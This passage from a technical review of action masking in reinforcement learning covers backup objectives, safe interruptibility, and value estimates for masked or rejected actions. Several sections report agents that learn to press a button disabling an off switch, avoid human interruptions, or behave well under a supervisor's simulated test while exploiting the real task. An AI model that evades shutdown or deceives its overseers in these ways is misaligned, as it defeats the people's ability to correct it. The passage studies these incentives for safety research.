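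Penalizing the distance between the chosen and the executed action restores the missing signal. With this penalty, one of the policy versions always matched or beat the penalized environment version, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

### Masks and projection compared

The ray mask avoids this aliasing problem because it maps different actions in the full space to different executed actions. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares it with projection in training that uses derivatives of the environment's dynamics. When the best action was itself safe, both did worse than training without a safeguard, and projection did worse than the ray mask. Adding a regularization term for the safeguard brought projection level with unsafeguarded training. The best quadrotor results came from a regularized ray mask with a curved mapping, which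 converged in all ten runs. The advantage of masks over projection therefore depends on whether the projection is regularized in this way.

The same choice arises with flow-matching policies, which turn random noise into an action over several steps. *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning* (2025) reports that clipping the output of a related type of policy makes learning unstable, because the policy's outputs no longer match the actions on which the Q estimates are based. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) scales each step of the flow along a ray into the allowed region and applies this scaling during training. The designer still has to specify the region by hand, in a form that makes its edge easy to compute.

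Training with the mask isn't possible if the constraint is unknown until deployment. *CS-Pi* (2026) considers this case for flow-matching policies. Redrawing until an action is allowed samples exactly from the restricted density, but takes 1/Z(s) draws on average, or a thousand if Z(s) is 0.001. Projection needs only one draw, but may produce an action that the policy would almost never choose, such as a jerky movement. *CS-Pi* combines the two by projecting the draw, adding noise to the result and refining it with the policy again. It repeats these steps until the policy's output is allowed without projection.

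## How a mask changes the values of the states that lead to it

When a mask blocks a profitable action, every state that leads to it may lose value. Whether the learned values reflect this loss depends on whether the backup computes the next state's value using only the actions the mask allows.

### Left or Right

An agent can go right or left. If it goes right, it receives a reward of 6 and the episode ends. If it goes left, it reaches a state with two actions, a safe one that gives a reward of 4 and a disallowed one that gives a reward of 10. There is no discounting, and the agent already has accurate estimates of all three rewards, perhaps because it practised before the designer switched the mask on.

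An agent that backs up the best of all actions values Left at 10 and Right at 6, so it goes left. The mask allows only the safe action there, so the agent receives 4. An agent that backs up the best allowed action values Left at 4, so it goes right and receives 6.

Suppose the designer now removes the mask and stops training. The agent that ignored the mask in its backups goes left again, but this time it takes the action with a reward of 10. The agent that took the mask into account still values Left at 4, so it goes right and gets 6. To correct that estimate, it would need more training in which it occasionally tries Left.

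These agents choose differently only because the reward for Right is between 4 and 10. Both would go left if it were 3 and right if it were 12. The two backups agree when the mask blocks only useless actions and the agent's estimates for those actions are accurate. Discounting shrinks the difference between their values in earlier states. With γ = 0.99, the gap of 6 falls to about 2.2 in a state 100 steps earlier.

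A programmer who masks DQN's choice of action but forgets the backup gets an agent that goes left.

### Four objectives that a mask pulls apart

Langlois and Everitt model altered actions with a modified-action Markov decision process (MDP), which adds one function, P_A(a | π, s), to an ordinary MDP. This function gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. They call π the virtual policy and the distribution of executed actions the empirical policy. For a mask, these are the unmasked and masked policies, respectively. Because the function can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who inspects the agent's network before letting it act.

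Algorithms with different objectives can all reach an optimal policy in an ordinary MDP, but those objectives can lead to different policies when something modifies the actions.

The goal of reward maximisation is to find the policy with the highest expected return while the modification is in force. Evolution strategies do this by trying many variants of a policy and moving toward those that score well, without estimating the value of any state. A policy meets this objective exactly when it is optimal for the modified process (Proposition 1), so at the fork it goes right.

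Bellman optimality is the objective behind Q-learning. It requires that

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max over all a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

and that the policy pick the action with the highest Q in each state. P_A doesn't appear in either condition. Proposition 2 therefore states that the solutions are the optimal values and policies of the underlying MDP, as if there were no modification. At the fork, this objective values Left at 10.

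With a mask, the next action a′ in Sarsa's backup can be either the action the policy proposes or the one the agent executes. The virtual policy value objective draws a′ from the policy π, before the modification, and the empirical policy value objective draws it from the executed actions. Proposition 3 shows that the virtual objective has the same solutions as Bellman optimality, so its solutions don't account for the mask either. Proposition 4 shows that the empirical objective gives the true values of the agent's executed behaviour for any fixed policy. Under the empirical objective, the value of Left is 4.

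The author calculated the results in the table by applying these objectives to the fork. The last row adds Q-learning with a backup over allowed actions, and the last column assumes that training stops before the designer lifts the mask.

| Objective | Value of Left | Choice | Return with mask | Return after lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | 4 | Right | 6 | 6 |
| Bellman optimality | 10 | Left | 4 | 10 |
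| Virtual policy value | 10 | Left | 4 | 10 |
| Empirical policy value | 4 | Right | 6 | 6 |
| Best allowed action | 4 | Right | 6 | 6 |

The empirical objective accounts for the modification in later steps but not in the current one. The policy must still choose the action with the highest Q, even if the modification will replace that action. The objective can therefore have no solution, as an example in Langlois and Everitt's appendix shows. In a single state, action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same state, with γ = 0.9. If the policy always picks action 3, the modification replaces it with action 2. For a policy that mixes actions 1 and 3, action 3 is worth at least 2.8, so the policy should always pick it. But if it does, the modification makes action 3 worth only −0.8, so the policy should pick action 1.

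An ordinary mask, which doesn't react to the policy in this way, causes a different problem (author's working). In the state to the left of the fork, the disallowed action has the highest Q. A purely greedy policy gives the allowed actions no probability, so Z(s) is zero and the masked policy is undefined. Random exploration makes Z(s) positive, but it spreads probability equally over the actions, so the masked agent picks at random among the allowed ones. If that state had another allowed action worth 0, the agent's average return from there would be 2, and Sarsa with executed actions would value Left at 2 instead of 4. Programs avoid this by choosing greedily among the allowed actions only.

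### Where masked policy gradients fit

Langlois and Everitt don't analyse masked policy gradients, but Huang and Ontañón's proposition shows that these methods pursue reward maximisation. Following the correct gradient raises the expected return of the masked policy, although training may stop at a local optimum. At the fork, the policy learns to go right. PPO's value network also learns from the masked policy's returns, so it learns a value of 4 for the state on the left, which is the value that Proposition 4 describes.

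By the author's reasoning, naive masking also learns to go right in this example. Both actions are allowed at the fork, so the naive and correct gradients are the same there, and the return is higher for Right (6) than for Left (4). The gradients differ only in the state on the left, where naive masking also changes how much probability the unmasked policy gives to the disallowed action. This assumes that each state has its own logits. In a neural network with shared weights, the error could spread to the fork.

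In the appendix, Langlois and Everitt test REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, but on a very different modification. Three actions give rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the modification gives higher probability to actions that the policy gives lower probability. The evolution strategy learned to prefer the worst action and received 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best action and received −0.46, and REINFORCE did worse, at −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work. The result has little bearing on masks, which preserve the policy's preferences among allowed actions instead of reversing them.

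### Interrupting a robot without teaching it to avoid interruptions

Values that ignore a modification can be useful when people need to intervene during training. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a human shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. The average reward for going outside falls to 0.5, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors. The human wanted only to protect the robot, but the interventions affect its values as if they were part of the task.

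Orseau and Armstrong's solution moves the interruption from the environment into the agent. When someone interrupts the robot, it temporarily follows another policy, which might make it stop or step back from a cliff. The executed policy is

θ · I(s) · π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a | s)

Here π_INT is the interruption policy, I(s) is a number between 0 and 1 that determines whether to interrupt in state s, and θ is an upper limit on the probability of interrupting. θ is the chance that the agent obeys once a human has pressed the stop button, not how often a human presses it. The mask at the fork fits this formula if I(s) is 1 in the state on the left, π_INT takes the safe action and θ is 1.

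The definition of safe interruptibility concerns the agent's own policy π, without the interruptions. An agent is safely interruptible if, for any I and π_INT, θ can rise toward 1 on some schedule while π still becomes as good as the optimal policy for the uninterrupted task. The comparison starts from the situations that the interrupted agent reaches and assumes no further interruptions. The definition therefore doesn't require the agent to earn as much as possible under continued interruption, and at the fork a safely interruptible agent learns to go left.

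Q-learning satisfies this definition because it backs up the maximum over all actions in the next state. Interruptions affect which actions the agent tries, but not the values its estimates converge to. Sarsa backs up the executed action, so its values include the interruptions. At the fork, by the author's calculation, its value for Left is 4θ + 10(1 − θ). Once θ exceeds two thirds, this is less than 6 and the agent goes right. Orseau and Armstrong use a similar example to prove that Sarsa does not satisfy the definition. In their example, a route is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 with them once θ reaches 0.5, and an agent can earn 1.8 by avoiding it.

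A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. The modified algorithm, Safe Sarsa, samples the next action used in its update from the policy π, even when the agent executes a different action. Langlois and Everitt's Virtual Sarsa uses the same update.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea to several agents. It requires that agents keep trying every action in every state and that, for a given state and set of actions, the update not depend on the probability of an interruption. Q-learning meets the requirement on updates because it uses only the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Sarsa also uses the next action, which an interruption may have changed.

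With several agents, however, one agent's interruptions become part of another's environment. In El Mhamdi and colleagues' example, two self-driving cars follow each other on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision, so Bob's car learns to drive too close. Backing up over all of the actions of Bob's car can't prevent this, because Adam is the one who interrupts. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that agents that observe everyone's actions can still learn safely. Agents that observe only their own actions need a signal when an interruption occurs so that they can discard the affected data. The same problem should arise when a mask restricts one agent and another agent learns from the results.

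### Every action must still occur

The guarantees for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa require the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often, which a permanent mask prevents. If some actions are no longer tried, the agent's estimates may never reach the right values. Orseau and Armstrong warn that interrupting with probability one can prevent this exploration, so θ rises toward 1 but stays below it during training.

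One of their schedules depends on n, the number of visits to a state. The agent explores with probability c/√n, and θ equals 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. Each action then has a probability of at least cc′/n divided by the number of actions. The sum of these probabilities over all visits grows without limit, but very slowly. With two actions and both constants equal to 1, each action is guaranteed an average of only about seven tries in a million visits, by this report's calculation. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that such slow schedules allow for the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt at every step, and that practical systems could use faster ones.

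Langlois and Everitt's convergence theorems have the same condition. Under it, Q-learning converges to the optimal values of the underlying MDP (Theorem 6), and so does Virtual Sarsa (Theorem 7). Both theorems apply to agents that keep a separate estimate for every state and action. Only executed actions count toward the condition, so ordinary random exploration doesn't guarantee that it holds. If the modification blocks a disallowed action every time the agent proposes it, the estimate for that action never changes.

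The value of 10 for Left therefore depends on the agent having practised without the mask. If the mask had been on from the start, a backup over all actions would have included an initial guess that no data corrected, and Left could have ended up with almost any value of 4 or more. The theorems show that an agent can learn to ignore a mask that sometimes lets actions through, but even seven exceptions may be too many if the mask is meant to keep the agent out of lava.

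According to Theorem 8, Sarsa with executed actions converges if its objective has a solution. This result is less secure (author's working). All three theorems rest on Theorem 5, which covers any rule for choosing the backed-up action from the current estimates. According to Theorem 5, if a solution exists and the rule and learning rates settle down suitably, the solution is unique and the estimates converge to it.

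But there can be more than one solution. Suppose a single state has two actions, with rewards 0 and 1, that both return to that state, and γ = 0.9. The rule backs up the second action's estimate if it is at least 5, and the first action's otherwise. Estimates of 9 and 10 satisfy the equations, as do 0 and 1. The proof mistakenly assumes that the rule picks the same action for the current estimates as for the solution. Theorems 6 and 7 don't depend on this step, since Orseau and Armstrong prove convergence to the maximum directly. They also prove that Sarsa's estimates converge when the interruption policy is fixed. For more general modifications, Theorem 8 needs an extra condition.

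### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents small test environments for safety problems. Two of these environments involve changes to the agent's actions. In both, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

In the Off-Switch environment, the agent must pass through a corridor tile where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends. It can take a detour to press a button that disables the interruption, but Leike and colleagues want it to ignore the button. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same environment, reports that the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points without an interruption, while the detour takes 12 steps and earns 38. The paper gives the direct route's average return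 as −29, because an interrupted episode earns −100. Pressing the button therefore yields a much higher average return.

In the Whisky-Gold environment, the agent can walk through a flask of whisky on its way to the gold. The whisky gives 5 extra points, but afterwards the agent picks a random action 90 percent of the time, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. Leike and colleagues want the agent to foresee this change in its behaviour and avoid the whisky.

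They tested A2C, an on-policy policy-gradient method, and Rainbow, an extension of DQN. A2C learned to press the button, as expected of an algorithm that maximises the return under interruptions. Rainbow ignored the button but drank the whisky. When they replaced Rainbow's Q-learning update with Sarsa's, it avoided the whisky. They didn't test A2C with the whisky, because the whisky modifies a type of exploration that A2C doesn't use.

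Rainbow's indifference to the button depended on how the program recorded interruptions. When the agent tried to move left but the interruption made it move up into a wall, the program had to store "up" as the action. If it had stored "left", moving left would have appeared to fail sometimes on that tile, as if the interruption were part of the environment.

Q-learning has no protection against interruptions of that kind. In an informal experiment, Möhn ended the episode whenever a cart balancing a pole moved too far to the right. With these interruptions, the cart's average position was further left under both Q-learning and a version of Sarsa, as expected if both avoided interruptions. However, the results varied a lot, and Möhn draws no firm conclusion.

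Langlois and Everitt repeated both gridworld tests with simple tables instead of neural networks:

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm did what the designers wanted in both environments. Algorithms that ignored changes to their actions left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while those that accounted for them avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

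To make learning easier, Langlois and Everitt shrank the whisky grid to four cells by two. Random moves do less harm on a small grid, so they biased these moves away from the gold. The paper is inconsistent about the number of runs, giving 15 in the plots and 10 in the appendix, and about the training length, giving both 100 million and 10 million steps. According to the appendix, each algorithm's final policies all agreed, although some Virtual Sarsa runs switched between strategies during training in the Off-Switch environment. Langlois and Everitt attribute this switching to a fixed learning rate.

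### Why on-policy versus off-policy doesn't decide

Leike and colleagues attribute their results to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. Off-policy algorithms learn the best policy assuming the agent can follow it, so Rainbow learns to drink the whisky and then walk straight to the gold. On-policy algorithms learn how well the agent's actual behaviour performs, including its random moves.

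This explanation fits Q-learning and ordinary Sarsa, but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and behaves like Q-learning. Masked DQN is also an exception. It is off-policy, but it backs up over only the allowed actions, so its values reflect the mask and it goes right at the fork. Whether the values reflect the mask depends on which action's value the algorithm uses in the backup.

Leike and colleagues' set-up supports this. They turned off Rainbow's multi-step returns, which add up the real rewards from several steps before relying on an estimate, because with three-step returns the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Those returns include the results of the agent's random moves. Similarly, an agent that goes left at the fork and uses a two-step return records 4, even if its one-step backup would take the maximum over all actions. A programmer who wants values that ignore the mask therefore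 has to avoid multi-step returns or correct them.

### Planning around a mask or trying to escape it

If an agent's values don't account for the mask, they give it no reason to avoid the mask. Suppose the agent at the fork can also give up 1 point to switch the mask off before going left. If its values don't account for the mask, it expects 10 from going left directly and 9 from switching the mask off first, so it leaves the mask on. If they do, it expects 4 from Left, 6 from Right and 9 from switching the mask off, so it switches the mask off. The agent faces the same choice in the Off-Switch environment, where it loses 4 points by taking the detour.

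However, these values mispredict the return while the mask is on. The agent expects 10 from going left but receives 4, and it keeps going left even though going right would return 6. More training doesn't help, because the error comes from the objective, not from a lack of data. Using these values to forecast performance or to choose between two masked policies will give the wrong answer.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent might work around a modification. It can steer toward states where the modification restricts it less, or it can change its policy to avoid triggering the modification. Reward maximisation can encourage both, while the empirical policy value objective can encourage only the first. In an experiment where a supervisor tested the agent's policy in simulation, only the evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit a flaw in the real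 task. A mask that depends only on the state prevents this kind of deception, because changing the policy does not change which actions are allowed. The agent can still avoid the masked state or disable the mask.

These conclusions about incentives come partly from causal diagrams. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar, Everitt and colleagues, 2022) later showed that different readings of the same diagram can lead to different conclusions. It also redrew the diagram for modified actions, because the original seemed to imply that the agent observes the modification before it acts. Propositions 1 to 4 don't depend on the diagrams, since their proofs use only the equations.

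An algorithm can behave well in both gridworlds if the designer decides separately how to treat each intervention. Langlois and Everitt point out that if the program records the action the agent proposed before the whisky changed it, Q-learning treats the whisky's effect as part of the environment and avoids the whisky. This works when the modification depends only on the policy's probabilities in the current state.

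With a mask, the designer can make the same choice in the backup. By the author's reasoning, a program could use one mask to select actions and another, less restrictive one to calculate values. In the car paint shop, a car physically can't be stored in a full lane, so the agent should plan around this and the backup should exclude the action. If a supervisor temporarily forbids an action that is possible and rewarding, the backup could still include it, provided the agent has reliable data on its reward.

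Choosing whether values should account for a restriction is harder when the restriction is predictable. Orseau and Armstrong describe an agent that people switch off every night at 2 a.m. It shouldn't resist, but it should finish or secure its work beforehand. The agent has no reason to prepare if its values ignore the interruption, but it may have a reason to prevent the interruption if its values include it. They suggest that this case may need a completely different solution.

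## What value estimates say about actions that are never tried

The network in DQN outputs a value for every action, including those the mask blocks. Each training step corrects only the output for the action the agent took. A permanently masked action therefore never gets a target, but any code that ranks all the actions or takes a maximum over them will still use its value.

### Starting values and ranks

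If the agent keeps its estimates in a table, the entry for a masked action stays at its starting value. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proves that Q-learning then converges to the optimal values of a substitute problem, in which every untried action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its starting value. Q-learning therefore treats an untried action with a starting value of 5 as a certain reward of 5.

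Neural networks usually start with outputs near zero. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) calls this a pessimistic start when rewards are never negative, because zero is then the lowest possible value. If a masked action's estimate is 0, its true value has no effect on how it ranks against the allowed actions. It ranks last when the allowed actions are worth 1, 2 and 3, but first when the agent loses points at every step and they are worth −3, −2 and −1.

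When a backup takes the maximum over all actions, including masked ones, a masked action distorts the values of earlier steps only if it ranks first. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and γ is 0.9. In some state, the best allowed action is worth −5, but a masked action has an estimated value of 0. The step into that state should be worth −1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −5.5, but the backup gives it −1. The step before that gets −1.9 instead of −5.95. The error shrinks by only a tenth with each step back, from 5 to 4.5 to 4.05.

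If every state has a masked action with an estimated value of 0, every allowed action gets a value of −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1. A step toward the goal then has the same value as a step away from it, so the agent can't learn from these values which step is better.

### What the network fills in

Training a neural network also changes its value estimates for untried actions. Rashid and colleagues set the final bias of ten small networks to 3, so that every prediction started high, and trained them on a few data points. Away from those points, the trained networks' predictions differed widely. A programmer therefore can't rely on the starting bias to keep masked actions at the top or bottom of the ranking.

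The output for a masked action can change through the state features or through the action's weights (author's working). In a typical network, the last layer computes Q(s, a) as their product, φ(s)·w_a, which also appears in the suppression theorem by Zabounidis and colleagues. If the mask blocks an action in every state, w_a never changes, but φ(s) does as the network learns about other actions, so the output drifts without any data about the masked action.

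If the mask blocks an action only in some states, its estimated value in those states is extrapolated from the states where it is allowed. Suppose an agent may descend only at a staircase, where descending is worth 10, and the value estimate for "descend" is linear in the state's features, with weights w_a that start at zero. If the feature vectors for the staircase and the corridor each have length 1, and their dot product is 0.8, training at the staircase alone gives "descend" a value of 8 in the corridor, where it does nothing. If the best allowed action in the corridor is worth 7, a maximum over all actions picks "descend".

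An overlap of 0.8 is realistic. In agents trained with a mask, Zabounidis and colleagues found a correlation of about that size between features of states where an action is allowed and states where it isn't. They attribute this to masked training giving the network no signal for distinguishing the two kinds of state. They studied PPO agents, but a Q-network trained only on allowed actions lacks the same signal.

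With continuous actions, an estimated value that rises toward the edge of the data tends to keep rising beyond it. According to *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), this happens because networks built from the common ReLU unit tend to continue in a straight line outside their data. In four datasets, the recorded actions averaged 62 to 84 percent of the maximum size, while the actions with the highest estimated value averaged 95 to 99 percent.

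PPO's critic estimates only V(s), the value of a state under the masked policy. It doesn't estimate the values of individual actions, so no estimate for a masked action can enter a target through a maximum. For the same reason, the critic can't be used to measure how much expected return the agent loses because of the mask in a given state. The critic's estimates are untested for states that the agent could reach only through a disallowed action, such as the rooms behind a forbidden door. The policy network still has a logit for each masked action, but PPO doesn't use those logits to estimate values.

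### The same error in fixed data

Fujimoto and colleagues described this problem in batch reinforcement learning, now usually called offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. They used the term "extrapolation error" for the unrealistic values that the network gives to state-action pairs missing from the data.

The experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. In one test, two DDPG agents learned at the same time from the same million steps of data, but only one chose the actions that generated it. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, the data came from an expert. The learning agent soon learned to select actions the expert had never taken, and its value estimates grew without limit.

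Extrapolation errors can go in either direction, but taking the maximum over actions favors estimates that are too high. An agent that is free to try any action can correct these errors, because it tends to choose overrated actions and then lowers their estimates when the returns are worse than predicted. An agent trained on fixed data never gets those returns, and neither does a masked agent, however long it trains, because the data it collects never includes a disallowed action.

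The remedy that Fujimoto and colleagues propose is itself a mask. Their batch-constrained Q-learning takes the maximum in the next state only over actions that the data contains for that state:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)), over a′ with (s′, a′) in the data

where α is the learning rate. If the environment is deterministic and the data consists of complete episodes, this converges to the best policy that uses only recorded actions. That policy is at least as good as the one that collected the data, from any recorded state.

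Data from a masked agent can therefore be used in place of the mask (author's working). The data contains no disallowed actions, so the restricted maximum excludes them even if nobody stored the mask. However, it also excludes allowed actions that the agent never tried.

The rule works only when states recur exactly. For larger problems, Fujimoto and colleagues train a generative model to propose actions similar to those in the data, and the agent picks the proposal with the highest value. This method, BCQ, was the only one they tested that matched or beat the policy that collected the data in every task. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) adapts BCQ to discrete actions and reports that the algorithms with the best scores on Atari games also had stable value estimates.

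The problem is still a standard topic, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same process, in which the maximum selects an untried action and the backup spreads its error. Many newer methods lower the values of untried actions instead of excluding them. For example, conservative Q-learning penalizes the estimates of actions outside the data, as described in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Penalized Action Noise Injection* (2025) adds random noise to recorded actions and reduces the target by the squared distance between the noisy and recorded actions. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions* trains the network to give the lowest possible return to actions 100 to 1,000 times beyond the physical limits, so that the estimates slope downward at the edge of the data.

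Penalizing the value estimates of untried actions makes the estimates safe to maximize over but harder to interpret. A low estimate may mean that the action leads to a bad result or only that it was never tried.

### When the environment rejects an action

In some systems, the agent can pick a disallowed action, and the environment refuses to carry it out. The agent then does get data about the action, but the data is misleading. Suppose a rejection gives no reward and leaves the state unchanged. The next state is s again, so the Q-learning backup becomes

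Q(s, rejected) = 0 + γ · max Q(s, a)

With γ = 0.99 and a best value of 1, the rejected action has a value of 0.99, because the agent can take the best action next and loses only one step of discounting. This estimate is correct, but a small error in the network is enough to rank the rejected action above the best one.

The rejected action can also outrank allowed actions. If the agent steps away from the goal and has to step back, it loses two steps, so that move is worth 0.99² ≈ 0.98. When the best value is negative, the rejected action can outrank even the best allowed action. If the best allowed action is worth −20 and a rejection carries no penalty, the agent does best by having its actions rejected forever, for a return of 0.

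Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018), in *Learn What Not to Learn*, estimate what so small a gap costs. The gap between the best action and one that does nothing is (1 − γ) times the state's value V. They combine this with a known lower bound on the data needed to tell actions apart, and arrive at a number of wasted samples per useless action that grows as

V⁻² · (1 − γ)⁻⁵

For γ = 0.99, the second factor is 10 billion. The bound describes the hardest possible problems, so an ordinary game should need far fewer samples, but the bound grows quickly as γ approaches one.

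Changing the backup can widen the gap without any signal that the action was disallowed. In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) point out that the ordinary backup assumes the agent will choose better the next time it is in the same state. Their consistent Bellman operator instead assumes that the agent repeats the action until the state changes. For a rejected action, this gives Q = γ · Q, whose only solution is 0. The gap grows from 0.01 to 1, and the value of the best action stays the same.

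This operator requires the program to detect that the state has not changed, which is difficult if the observation includes a clock or several past frames. Bellemare and colleagues therefore derive related operators for neural networks. Replacing DQN's learning rule with one of these operators clearly improved its results across 60 Atari games.

### The frontier loss

Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, assume that the environment reports each rejection. Their algorithm, DQN-F, uses this report to push the value of the rejected action a⁻ below the values of all allowed actions by a margin m. The extra term in the training objective is the frontier loss:

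J = Q(s, a⁻) − min [Q(s, a) − m], over allowed a

In their experiments, m is 0.1, and the frontier loss has half the weight of DQN's ordinary loss.

To compute the minimum, the program needs the set of actions allowed in s, but the agent rarely visits the same state twice. Seurin and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict whether each action is allowed. Each step provides one training label, for the action the agent took. The program counts an action as allowed only if the network's output exceeds a threshold.

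Seurin and colleagues compared DQN-F with ordinary DQN on two tasks. In MiniGrid, an agent searches a maze for the exit. There are three moves, each in five copies, and the colour of a room determines which copy works there, so only 3 of the 15 actions are allowed in any room. DQN reached the exit 20 percent of the time. It often learned the right actions for one room and then repeated forbidden ones in the next. In TextWorld, a text adventure with three rooms, seven objects and 46 possible commands, DQN solved the game half the time. DQN-F chose fewer forbidden actions and succeeded more often in both tasks. However, they show its success rates only as curves, averaged over five runs in MiniGrid and nine in TextWorld.

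The narrow gap of 0.01 can't explain all of DQN's failures, because in the TextWorld runs that failed, the agent never found the reward. With no reward, all values are near zero and the self-loop formula gives no gap. The frontier loss can separate valid actions from rejected ones as soon as the first rejection occurs, so it also helps the agent explore.

The paper's pseudocode doesn't match its formula (author's working). In the example with values of 1, 0.99 and 0.98, the formula requires the rejected action's value to fall from 0.99 to 0.88, which is 0.1 below the worst allowed action's value. The pseudocode applies the loss only if the rejected action's value is more than 0.1 above the worst allowed action's, so it would leave the value at 0.99. The experiments may have used either rule.

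### A prohibition inside the value

The frontier loss distorts the Q-value, which no longer measures only what happens after an action. The Bellman equation gives the rejected action a value of 0.99, while the frontier loss pushes the estimate toward 0.88. The author calculates that if both losses are squared errors and the other values stay fixed, the estimate settles at about 0.95, which is neither the expected return nor the value the rule requires. Training can also reduce the frontier loss by raising the estimate for the worst allowed action, which distorts that estimate too.

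While the prohibition lasts, this does little harm to the backup, since the maximum usually falls on an allowed action. But nobody can infer the action's consequences from the value 0.95. If the classifier wrongly labels a good action as disallowed, the low values of other actions are no longer the right standard for comparison, although the agent can still try the mislabeled action.

*Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025) splits the reward into several components and learns a separate Q-value for each, so they are not mixed in a single estimate. The agent chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of these Q-values. A weight of zero switches a component off, and a negative weight turns it into a penalty. Despite its name, the method masks parts of the reward and leaves every action available.

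The method was tested on the card game Coup, in which players can lie about their cards. The agent received 10 points for winning and 1 point each for lying successfully, catching an opponent's lie and tricking an opponent into a false accusation. After training, switching off or penalizing the component for lying made the agents more honest, and they still won games. A program could also record rejections in such a component, so that the task value stays at 0.99 and the prohibition is stored as a separate number.

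The separation is imperfect because each component's value depends on the agent's later actions, which depend on the weights. Keane and colleagues prove that the weighted sum converges to the optimal values, but their proof doesn't cover components whose weight was zero during training.

### Learning which actions to eliminate

Zahavy and colleagues exclude disallowed actions from action selection and from the backup, but leave their value estimates alone. Their agent, AE-DQN, has to learn the mask. After each action, the environment sends an elimination signal, which is 1 if no optimal policy would take that action in that state. A second network learns to predict this signal, and the agent uses the predictions to decide which actions to exclude.

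The danger is that the agent removes a good action and then never collects the data that would reveal the mistake. To prevent this, the program fits a linear regression for each action to the features in the second network's last layer. It removes the action only if

predicted signal − uncertainty > ℓ

where ℓ is the highest average signal that a good action can have. In the experiments, ℓ is 0.6. An action with a predicted signal of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.2 is out, because 0.7 exceeds 0.6. With an uncertainty of 0.4, it stays. The prediction for an untried action starts at zero, so the agent can't eliminate an action that it has never tried anywhere.

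If the signal is linear in the features, this rule keeps every good action with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. Zahavy and colleagues prove that Q-learning then converges to the optimal values of the good actions, provided the agent keeps trying them. The agent tries each bad action at most 4β/(u − ℓ)² + 1 times, where u is the lowest average signal of a bad action and β sets the width of the uncertainty. With β = 0.5, as in the experiments, and u = 1, the limit is 13 tries by the author's calculation.

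The guarantee is weaker in practice. The theory lets β grow slowly with the amount of data, but the experiments keep it fixed. The features also change as the network trains, so the program has to refit the regression at regular intervals. Nothing ensures that the signal is linear in the features.

The main test was Zork, a text adventure that answers impossible commands with messages such as "you cannot take that". In a short quest with 215 commands, AE-DQN did much better than DQN and about as well as an agent given only 35 relevant commands. In the full game, where the maximum score is 350, AE-DQN scored 39 with 131 commands and 16 with 1,227, both after a million steps. Earlier agents had scored 13.5 with roughly 150 commands and 8.8 with roughly 500. The AE-DQN scores for the full game are averages of each run's best score, so its typical score was lower.

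Seurin and colleagues object that removing an allowed action can do irreversible damage, while their own method only slightly adjusts the action's value. The uncertainty term makes wrongly removing an action less likely, but doesn't reverse the error once it happens. If the agent wrongly eliminates an action in every state where it would be useful, the regression gets no new data on that action from those states.

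Later methods obtain the mask in other ways. *No Prior Mask* removes actions that a similarity measure identifies as redundant, so it needs no elimination signal. Zabounidis and colleagues criticize earlier elimination methods for not measuring how much harm a wrong mask does. They train a network to predict the mask using two losses, one of which gives more weight to errors that would change the policy more. A mistake about a staircase can therefore count more than one about an ordinary step.

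In Reboul and colleagues' model, each attempt reveals an action's exact score, which removes the statistical uncertainty. The program keeps every scoring rule that fits the scores so far. It certifies an action as valid if all of these rules allow it, certifies it as invalid if all of them forbid it, and otherwise leaves it uncertified.

Their planning algorithm then deliberately assigns a value to the uncertified actions. It plans with certified actions and treats any attempt at an uncertified one as the end of the episode, with a fixed reward λ. Q-learning solves the same substitute problem by accident when an untried action keeps its starting value. The planning algorithm sets λ to the smallest reward that makes the plan look as good as the best return under any mask still possible, which is why the agent takes the corridor first in their example with the doors.

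## What a trained policy does when the mask is removed

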